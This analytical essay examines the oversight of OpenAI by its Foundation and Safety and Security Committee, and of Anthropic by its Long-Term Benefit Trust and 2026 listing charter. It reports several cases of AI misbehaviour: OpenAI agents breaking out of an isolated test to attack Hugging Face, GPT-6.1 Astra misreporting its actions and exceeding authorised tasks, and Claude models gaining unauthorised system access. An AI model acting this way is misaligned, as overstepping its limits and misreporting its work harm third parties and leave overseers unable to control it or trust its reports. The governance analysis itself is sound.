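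Christiano worries that AI systems may soon automate AI research. OpenAI had predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. Better systems could then help build still better ones, and he thought this could lead to more progress in six months than in most of the past decade. Developers also train AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to maximize reward, and he worries that this could lead the agents to evade human control and conceal what they have done.

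He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development where necessary. He wrote that his decision neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

The Foundation also disclosed that Christiano, as a senior technical adviser, will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. That is his government title, so the recusals appear to cover his government work and leave him free to vote on OpenAI's models at the SSC. Staying out of evaluations of other companies' models also makes him less likely to learn a competitor's secrets. However, the government loses the help of one of its leading experts on some of its most important work.

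The Foundation chose Christiano, so he is not the government-appointed director that McDonnell and Rozenshtein proposed. By the measure used in research on co-opted boards, he would count as co-opted because he joined under the current chief executive. His public statement is better evidence of his independence than that measure, but the people he oversees still make up most of the board that appointed him.

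### The attack on Hugging Face

The SSC's most serious challenge began before Christiano joined. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had meant to confine the agents to an isolated computing environment.

Not For Private Gain's review, which draws on reports by OpenAI and outside investigators, describes several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other, around 700 then took part in the attack.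 They stole Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied several of its private code repositories. OpenAI did not realise for a week that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI's staff decided to continue the tests, and it is not publicly known whether the SSC knew about any of the warnings. The committee's only documented involvement came afterwards, when OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the company's investigation.

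The attack also showed a limit of a veto over releases, because the agents did their damage during an internal evaluation, before anyone asked the committee to approve a public launch. The SSC's formal remit is wider than launches. It covers the safety practices used in developing models, and the approval right extends to safety-related actions in general. But a committee can intervene in a test only if someone tells it that the test has gone wrong.

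The SSC may not have the staff to gather information itself. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the committee's members are all part-time. When lawyers at the Musk trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The California memorandum entitles the Foundation to the staff and technology it reasonably needs from the PBC, free of charge, and lets the Foundation's board settle any disagreement about how much that is. The board could therefore demand more support for the SSC, but PBC directors hold most of its votes.

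### Two versions of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The company had paused some of Astra's training and testing in August while it strengthened security. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI maintains that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, and that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it.

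Critics replied that OpenAI was improvising. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether models are safe enough to release, dated from April 2025 and set out no safeguards for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical without having done so.

The attorneys general preserved the SSC's veto for cases like this. Sizov (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents. Under the 2025 agreements, the SSC presumably approved Astra or at least chose not to stop it. The public does not know how its members voted, what evidence they saw or whether they demanded changes.

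OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on September 28 that it would not release the model in October as planned (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own testing. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised.

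Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press. Rai's account does not mention the SSC, so the shelving is evidence that management was willing to give up a launch, but not that the committee forced it to. Executives may have expected the SSC to object, in which case its veto power influenced them without being used. They may equally have acted because another incident would have been embarrassing and expensive.

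The clearest evidence that the SSC has used its power predates both models. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He reported no pushback. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or for how long, so the delays could have been substantial interventions or a few extra days of testing.

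| Event | What OpenAI's management did | What the SSC is known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Releases before May 2026 | Accepted delays | Formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for information |
| Warnings before the Hugging Face attack | Continued or resumed the evaluations | Nothing public |
| Investigation of the attack | Investigated and published a technical report | Oversight of the investigation, according to OpenAI |
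| GPT-6 Astra | Paused some work, added safeguards and released the model | No public record of its decision |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved the release | Nothing public |

None of these cases shows the SSC stopping a release that management was determined to make. That could be because the committee settles disagreements early, or because it rarely disagrees with management. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which by publishing the committee's decisions, even some months late. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain asked it to use the first report to disclose when the SSC had required safety measures or delayed a model.

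Outside assessors may provide some of the missing information. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from within the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will send a team of six for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. None of the four organisations can stop a release. They would be most useful to the SSC if they gave it their full findings directly, before executives summarised them.

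### How constrained are the directors?

Jesse Fried, the critic of Ben & Jerry's independent board, told Gioino that OpenAI's directors are not really more constrained now than in 2023. He means that investors cannot stop them. The Foundation appoints the whole PBC board, the SSC can veto decisions on safety grounds, and shareholders can't vote out either group. Fried does not expect the current directors to do "anything crazy", partly because, he says, Altman selected them. But he argues that a governance structure has to work for decades, including under successors who get on less well with management.

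Fried also thinks the 2023 directors defeated their own purpose. They believed Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, yet he stayed, most of them lost their seats, and prominent safety researchers later left the company. Fried said in June 2026 that all the board members who cared about safety were gone. That is now hard to maintain, because D'Angelo, who voted for the dismissal, never left, and Christiano was appointed three months after Fried's remark.

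His legal point is sound, but the events of 2023 are poor evidence that OpenAI's directors can do as they like. Employees and Microsoft reversed the board's decision in five days without any legal right to do so. They probably have more reason to resist now, because investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, about ten times the valuation in the 2023 share sale. A decision that put the company's survival at risk could lead employees to threaten mass resignation again, whatever formal powers the SSC has.

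Not For Private Gain raises almost the opposite concern, that directors with so many ties to the company will use their powers too little. Both criticisms can be right, because the directors have great legal freedom to oppose management but, given how they are chosen, little reason to do so. Fried would let investors remove directors who go too far. That would reduce the danger of a reckless board, but it would give the final decision to people who profit from releases. Adding directors from outside the company's commercial circle would address the concern about underused powers without giving investors a veto, though it would increase Fried's concern about a reckless board.

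### The attorneys general as enforcers

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have a right to enforce OpenAI's mission under its agreements with them, whereas no outsider had a right to enforce Ben & Jerry's social mission under its agreement. This is the best answer to the charge that nobody can hold OpenAI's directors to their duties. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Neither OpenAI nor California's attorney general can end their memorandum alone, and disputes under it go to a court in San Francisco.

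Members of a Foundation committee must also be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior staff of the PBC four times a year. The Foundation must give the office at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a reduction in the Foundation's rights to choose directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review these changes and charge the Foundation for reasonable costs.

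The attorneys general have already persuaded OpenAI to change its plans and keep the nonprofit in control. Even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. But the attorneys general have less bargaining power now, because OpenAI has closed the multibillion-dollar deal for which it needed their cooperation.

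Attorneys general can also enforce some promises more easily than others. An attorney general could easily show that the Foundation had missed the deadline for a second separate director, or that the PBC had released a model after the SSC refused approval, but it would be much harder to show that directors who approved a release had secretly been thinking about revenue. The SSC may not have broken any promise if it approves a model that turns out to be dangerous. The directors' personal exposure to lawsuits depends on a separate body of law.

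Oversight by the attorneys general is also too slow to replace the SSC's. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face over a weekend, while the scheduled meetings with senior staff are three months apart. The attorneys general can protect the SSC's authority and can punish a failure or demand reforms afterwards, but only someone inside the company can stop a test while it is running.

### Plans for a stock-market listing

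Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft of its documents for a stock market listing but had not decided when to list. In November, Brockman, who had returned to OpenAI with Altman in 2023, said the company would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI President Brockman says IPO may be possible in 2027*.

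OpenAI has not announced a plan to change the Foundation's powers, and a listing need not affect them. If the Foundation kept its sole right to appoint directors, OpenAI would presumably be a controlled company, exempt from some stock-exchange rules on independence. The California memorandum would partly make up for that exemption, because it separately requires a majority of independent directors and independent committees for audit, pay and nominations.

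Investors may still dislike buying shares that give them no say over the board. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company try to renegotiate the 2025 agreement with the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contractual powers would survive a listing.

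The Foundation can also give up its Class N stock voluntarily, and the California memorandum leaves that choice to its board. Nine of the board's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company that would be trying to attract investors. If those nine favoured giving up the stock, Kolter and Christiano could not prevent it. California's attorney general would get at least 21 days' notice and could try to prevent it in that time.

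## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock listing

OpenAI's Foundation chooses its own directors, and most of them also sit on the board of the company they oversee. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects part of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. In spring 2026, the directors they had chosen formed a majority of the board for the first time. That majority lasted less than four months because one of those directors resigned in May and the trustees left his seat empty.

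### Why Anthropic created the trust

Anthropic justified the trust in 2023 with an argument about externalities, the effects of a transaction, good or bad, on people who took no part in it. A dangerous AI system might harm the general public, who can't negotiate with the company the way its customers, workers and suppliers can. Becoming a public benefit corporation let Anthropic's directors weigh the public's interests, but only shareholders could elect, remove or sue those directors. Anthropic wanted someone other than shareholders to choose some of them.

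Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday business. The trustees were there for rare decisions with extreme consequences. They were meant, for example, to give the company's leaders a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. Brian Israel, who was the company's general counsel, told TIME that Anthropic did not want to be "railroaded" into launching a model when it wasn't sure the model was safe.

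Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its Series A funding documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic and its lawyers used the time to look for weaknesses and redesign it.

### How the trust works

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the trust's designers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. The trustees of an ordinary trust manage property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, and this one has the same goal as Anthropic, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its trustees must also make sure the company balances its mission against shareholders' financial interests. They therefore cannot disregard profit, whereas the directors of OpenAI's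 PBC must disregard it when they decide safety questions.

The trust's main asset is Class T stock, which has almost no economic value but lets the trust elect and remove a set number of directors. In the original design, that number started at one of five and would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

Class T stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, the company must give them five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. This right is much weaker than the consent rights that protected King Street in the MPower dispute, because the trustees can't block the deal themselves. They would have five days to persuade the directors they elected or replace them. NDTV Profit's *Can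 An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive directly either.

The Trust is supposed to have five trustees, each serving a one-year term. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Because their terms are so short, the trustees re-evaluate each other every year, though no outsider takes part.

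Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, which pays them only for their time and service. In its account of the trust, Anthropic mentions no similar ban on equity for the directors the trustees elect, and notes that companies often pay directors in shares to align them with shareholders.

The trustees have a broad right to information, though it is most useful to those who know what to ask for. They can request anything reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, including company resources. Morley and colleagues list only a few grounds for refusal, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. Board observers' contracts are often far more restrictive.

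### From one seat to a majority

In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The company's charter gave the trust that right in November 2024, but the trustees were slow to use it.

| Date | Event | Directors chosen by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Planned date for electing the first director | None |
| May 2024 | Anthropic announces Jay Kreps | 1 of 4 |
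| July 2024 | The trust gains the right to a second seat | 1 of 4 |
| November 2024 | The trust gains the right to a third seat, a majority of five | 1 of 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 2 of 5 |
| February 13, 2026 | Anthropic announces Chris Liddell | 3 of 6 |
| Between mid-February and May 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 |

Anthropic (2026) announced Liddell's appointment without saying who had made it. Anthropic later announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority of the board, which is possible only if the trust had also appointed Liddell.

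Anthropic kept its four-year promise, and there is no public evidence that it obstructed the trustees. The trustees may have struggled to find willing candidates without conflicts of interest, and the trust had only three members for more than a year of that period. Even so, the trust went at least fifteen months without the majority it was entitled to. Italy's minority shareholders likewise left many of their reserved seats unused.

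*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the board in early October 2026. The trust had the right to four of the seven seats but had not replaced Kreps, who loops guessed had resigned because of a conflict of interest. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected.

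The empty seat mattered because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. If the trust's three appointees had wanted to delay a model and the other three directors had wanted to release it, Amodei would have decided. The trustees could have prevented such a tie by filling the seat.

### Who the trustees and their directors are

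Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees had expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Nine people had served as trustees by October 2026.

| Trustee | Background | On the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 |
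| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of effective altruism organisations | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 |
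| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |

Going by these dates, the trust has not had all five members since Matheny left in December 2023. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one seat was still vacant after Stubbs joined.

Christiano was the only specialist in technical AI safety among the original five. He left for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute more than two years before he joined OpenAI's SSC. None of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety. Anthropic noted when Fontaine joined that he had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Stubbs has the most technical background of the four. He uses AI tools in his research, has written about how to keep AI-assisted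 research reproducible, and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology.

The directors the Trust chose have mostly run large companies. Kreps co-founded the data software company Confluent, and Hastings co-founded Netflix. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drugmaker Novartis, perhaps has the most relevant experience, since he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Drug companies must show regulators evidence that a drug is safe before they can sell it, and safety advocates want roughly the same requirement for AI models.

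Narasimhan and Liddell also make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither has a background in AI safety research, so they probably depend on the company's staff to tell them which risks are serious. Anthropic could fairly reply that it promised AI safety expertise among the trustees, not the directors, and that directors mainly need to judge people and evidence. But the trustees have now lost most of that expertise too. Appointing an AI safety researcher to the empty seat on either the board or the trust would restore some of it.

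### A trustee becomes an executive

Cuéllar came closer than most trustees to having relevant expertise. When he joined the Trust in January, Anthropic (2026) cited his work co-leading California's working group on advanced AI models. He left the Trust on August 4 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*.

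For about six months, Cuéllar helped choose directors who oversee the Amodeis, and then he went to work for one of the Amodeis. Nothing suggests he treated the company leniently in return for a job. But other trustees now know that a senior position is possible, and a trustee who hopes for one has a reason to stay on good terms with management. The ban on equity doesn't remove this incentive. Anthropic could remove most of it by agreeing not to hire trustees for a few years after they leave.

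Anthropic expects Bernanke, one of the trustees, to contribute to its economic research as well as oversee it. He could learn a great deal about how Anthropic operates by doing so, but he may find it harder to criticise work he has helped with.

### What it took to override the trustees

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust or its powers. The trustees and shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the board could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can make changes without the trustees' consent, an arrangement Anthropic calls a "failsafe".

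Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers published the size of that supermajority in 2023. AI Lab Watch obtained the certificate from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds for amending the part that protects the trust. Shareholders could meet them through either of two kinds of vote.

| Kind of vote | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by group | A majority of the founders' voting stock, of Series A stock and of other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting stock, 50% of Series A stock and 75% of other voting preferred stock |
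| One combined vote | 75% of the voting power | 85% of the voting power |

(Preferred stock is the kind that investors buy in private funding rounds. Neither Class T stock nor non-voting preferred stock counted towards these thresholds.)

Anthropic told the public that an override would require "sufficiently large supermajorities". Until November 2025, however, bare majorities of three groups were enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* called the statement odd and misleading if it referred to this rule, but Anthropic may have been describing a rule in the trust agreement instead.

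From November 2025, holders of just over a quarter of the founders' stock could block a change to the trust in the separate votes. If the founders together held more than 15% of all votes, they could block the combined vote too. Outside investors therefore probably couldn't end the trust without the founders' help. The trust was most vulnerable when founders and investors wanted the same thing, which could happen with a profitable release that the trustees considered unsafe. The Series A investors offered some further protection, because Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, led that round. But shares can change hands, and Anthropic did not publish who held them.

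Amending this part of the certificate also required the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, six or seven, any two directors could block a change. Between May 2024 and May 2025, Anthropic had four directors, and the trust had chosen only one of them, Kreps. If the rule counted sitting directors instead of authorised seats, the other three made up exactly 75% of the board and could have approved a change over his objection, provided that shareholders agreed. The slow appointments may therefore have left the trust with too few directors to block a change when the shareholder thresholds were lowest.

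### The unpublished trust agreement

The certificate sets the powers of Class T stock, but a separate trust agreement governs the trustees who hold it. In 2024 AI Lab Watch concluded that directors chosen by the trust would eventually protect the trust well against changes to the certificate, but perhaps not against changes to the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

loops reached a similar conclusion after reading the version of the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. It contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Class T stock could become ordinary stock, but only if the trustees agreed. Any power to dismantle the trust would therefore have to come from the trust agreement.

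The trust agreement also determines who can sue the trustees. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue on its behalf, so Delaware law allows its founding documents to name someone else. According to Morley and colleagues, this agreement names Anthropic itself and groups of shareholders who have owned a minimum percentage of the company for a minimum period. Neither minimum was public.

AI Lab Watch worried that this could let the company or its shareholders subvert the trust. A trust of this kind normally names an enforcer, and somebody ought to be able to sue trustees who abuse their position, but the choice of enforcers is harder to defend. Shareholders might sue trustees who appointed directors hostile to profit for giving too little weight to shareholders' interests. They have much less reason to sue trustees who appoint directors too willing to approve risky models. Under the terms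 that the lawyers describe, neither the public nor any safety organisation has a right to sue. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the company's mission from outside.

A voting agreement among shareholders was also secret. The certificate implies that the trust is a party to it, and loops suggested that the agreement might restrict which directors the trustees can appoint. There is no evidence that it does, but outsiders could not rule it out.

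### Was the trust powerless?

AI Lab Watch had asked in an earlier post whether the trust might be powerless. It argued that the override could weaken the trust even if no one used it, because trustees who expect shareholders to remove their powers after an unpopular decision may avoid making one. From outside, that would look the same as agreement. The blog also suggested that Anthropic may have kept the thresholds secret because they would look weak.

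The certificate slightly improved the author's opinion. The author found no major problems in it but cautioned that an expert in corporate law should check it. Most of the original questions remained open, including why the trust had elected its first director about eight months late and how it had selected him.

The trust's designers had already argued that shareholders need the failsafe to protect them from the trustees' mistakes, because a new kind of institution is unlikely to be right on the first attempt. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and was not yet willing to recommend it to other companies. The thresholds were meant to rise as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. Without any override, a handful of people who choose their own successors could control the board of one of the world's most valuable companies indefinitely.

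Two months after Anthropic announced the trust, the failed dismissal of Sam Altman at OpenAI made the designers' caution look wise. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) compare Anthropic with OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's. They know of no other companies where people who choose their own successors can overrule investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit. Trusts and foundations also control The Hershey Company and Novo Nordisk, but the goals of those trusts and foundations mostly match investors' goals.

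Fried and Reiter call Anthropic's failsafe a "kill switch" and think it may explain why the company has avoided a similar crisis. The shorter version of *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) explains that a supermajority can both end the trust and remove the directors the trust appointed. But they accept the critics' main point that a switch protecting investors from overzealous trustees also makes it more likely that the trustees will do too little. They add that cautious trustees at one company may achieve little for society if competitors take the business it gives up.

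Their explanation for why Anthropic avoided a crisis is hard to test with a single company. The trust's appointees held a majority of board seats only briefly and had no public confrontation with management. If they never opposed management, Anthropic would have avoided a crisis with or without a kill switch.

"Powerless" is still too strong, because the trustees filled four board seats that investors or founders would otherwise have controlled, and from late 2025 an override through the certificate required very broad agreement. The critics were right about secrecy, though. The designers' argument is a reason to give shareholders an override, but not a reason for Anthropic to conceal its terms. Publishing the thresholds would have let outsiders judge how much freedom the trustees had, without weakening the protection the thresholds gave shareholders.

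### The trustees' influence on safety decisions

The trustees' best-documented influence is on board appointments. When Bahl and Robinson left, Shah credited them with helping to appoint Kreps and Hastings. The trustees also advise the board and management on important decisions, especially those involving the risks of AI, but Anthropic has not published that advice.

The Financial Times has reported that trustees gave advice on limiting the release of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. If the report is right, this is the clearest case of the trustees contributing to a release decision. It is weaker evidence than Zico Kolter's testimony about the delays that OpenAI's SSC requested, because the trustees could only advise and Anthropic's management had its own reasons for caution, including the harm that criminals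 could do with the model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions required the board to consult the trust before approving changes to the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

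The new policy took effect on February 24, eleven days after Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment. Directors chosen by the trust then held three of the six filled seats, enough to force a tie but not to outvote the others. Of the three trustees named in Anthropic's announcements at that point, Shah and Fontaine had served for at least eight months and Cuéllar for about five weeks. It is not publicly known whether the trustees supported the change, opposed it or asked for amendments. They might have agreed with management that pausing alone would only help less careful competitors. But the decision concerned the company's central safety promise and was close to the kind for which Anthropic had created the trust. A short public statement from the trustees would have shown whether they had examined it independently.

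The trust faced a more urgent test on July 30, when Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic then changed some of its security practices and planned an independent review with METR. The trustees had the right to ask for internal records of the incidents and to replace directors who had handled them badly. It is not publicly known whether they asked for anything. Five days after the disclosure, Cuéllar moved to management, which left the trust with three members.

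## Board seats under Anthropic's 2026 listing charter

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, under a charter that splits the power to choose directors among the trust, the founders and a committee of the board. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on October 26 in order to sell shares to the public. In it, the company promises that directors elected by the trust will make up a majority of the board, which means four of the seven directors. But according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust can appoint and remove only three directors by itself, and needs the committee's consent for a fourth.

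### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, including three board seats, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
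| F | Founder LLC, a company that the co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | None |

Classes F, T and E carry votes but no right to profits. Class N stock, which thezvi reports Google and Amazon hold, carries a right to profits but almost no votes. Both companies sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's, which is a good reason to keep them out of its board elections. A fund to which Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock for public benefit will also hold Class N. Class N shares generally become Class A shares, and gain a vote, when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

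*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the structure with that of the New York Times Company, where a family trust holds most of the special shares that elect most of the board. That family has also long run the newspaper. Anthropic separates those roles, giving one special share to outside trustees and another to the people who run the company.

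### Seven founders and one share

Anthropic recalculates the Class F share's weight for each vote so that it always equals 50.1% of the total, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. If the Class A shares carry 10 billion votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share gains about a billion votes too.

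Anthropic's founders have more durable control of their company than Mark Zuckerberg has of Meta. He would lose his majority by selling enough of his shares, but they could sell every Class A share they own and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority usually decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members can therefore control the outcome of a general shareholder vote. Even with his sister Daniela's support, Dario Amodei would need two more votes for a majority. Anthropic warns in the filing that buyers of Class A stock cannot change the outcome of such a vote "regardless of how they vote".

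Public investors gain real influence only if the founders cannot agree. If there is no majority inside Founder LLC, the Class F share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided enough Class A holders vote. For example, if the founders were split over a candidate who received 60% of the Class A votes, that candidate would also receive 60% of the Class F votes and win.

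### Counting the seats

Press reports seem to disagree about how many directors the trust elects. The Standard, carrying a Reuters report, says the trust will control a majority of the seats, which would be four of the seven. La Nación counts three directors elected by the trust, three elected by the other shareholders, and a seventh whom the trust nominates but who cannot join or leave the board without the consent of its nominating committee.

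The two counts are consistent if the seventh director is also a Class T director. Anthropic's filing describes the Class T directors as a majority of the authorised board, which three out of seven would not be. It also says that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" them, and the word "generally" allows for an exception. thezvi, who reviewed the filing in detail, also counts the Class T directors as a majority but calls one of their seats "trickier" than the others.

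| Seats | Who chooses the director | Whose consent is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | Nobody's |
| 3 | Class A and Class F holders, voting together | Nobody's |
| 1 | The trust | The nominating committee's, for both appointment and removal |

The trust can fill at most four of the board's seven seats, but it has sole control of only three. The founders' 50.1% of the vote lets them fill three seats, but none of the other four. Neither side has a majority, so if both vote as blocs, the seventh director casts the deciding vote.

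The trust's position is weaker than originally planned. In 2023 Anthropic expected the trust to elect three of five directors, or 60% of the board. It still elects three by itself, but on a board of seven those three hold 43% of the votes.

In the earlier seven-seat example, a united bloc of four decides every vote. A bloc of three decides 34% of votes if each of the other four directors independently backs a safety measure with probability 0.1. If the seventh director is instead a compromise candidate who backs half of all safety measures, and the other three still back a tenth, the bloc of three would decide about 64% of votes. If those other three, who are elected by shareholders, always voted no, the figure would fall to 50%, because the seventh director's vote would settle the outcome.

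That director would be unusually hard to remove. The trustees could dismiss the director only with the committee's consent, and the founders could not use that consent to force a removal the trustees opposed. The director could therefore be the board's most independent member. But the trustees and the committee must first agree on a candidate, and the committee could reject anyone with a record of opposing management.

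Refusing candidates would hurt the trust more than it would hurt the founders. An empty seat leaves three directors on each side, and a tied vote fails. Before the listing, Dario Amodei could break ties in most votes. If the new charter kept that rule, an empty seat would let the founders' side win most disputes. The committee could wait for a candidate it liked, while the trustees would be under pressure to offer one.

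Anthropic's promise of a trust-elected majority applies to authorised seats, not to directors in office. The company can therefore say its board has such a majority even while one of the trust's seats is empty, as Jay Kreps's was in early October 2026.

### The nominating committee's consent

Anthropic's status under Nasdaq's rules affects who can sit on the committee that must approve the seventh director. This is somewhat circular, because the trust's power over the board allows Anthropic to put a founder on a committee that limits the trust's power.

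IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic qualifies as a controlled company because the trust can elect a majority of the board. The Class F share would be a weaker basis for the claim because it carries a majority of the votes for only three of the seven seats.

Anthropic has said it will use the resulting exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules only for its nominating and governance committee, which would otherwise have to consist of independent directors. According to The Standard, the company is doing this to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is Anthropic's president, chairs its board and is the chief executive's sister, so she could not plausibly count as independent.

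There is less evidence that the founders will control the committee. La Nación reports that they are expected to, but a single founder on a committee of three could lose a vote two to one. For example, if the other two members were Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, the trust's directors could approve a nominee over Daniela Amodei's objection. If her brother or Yasmin Razavi sat with her, or if consent had to be unanimous, she might be able to block a nominee. The committee's membership and voting rule therefore matter as much as the consent requirement.

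The board usually chooses who sits on its committees, which makes the seventh director even more important. Unless the charter fixes the committee's membership, the trust's three directors could outvote the others and change it, but only with the seventh director's support.

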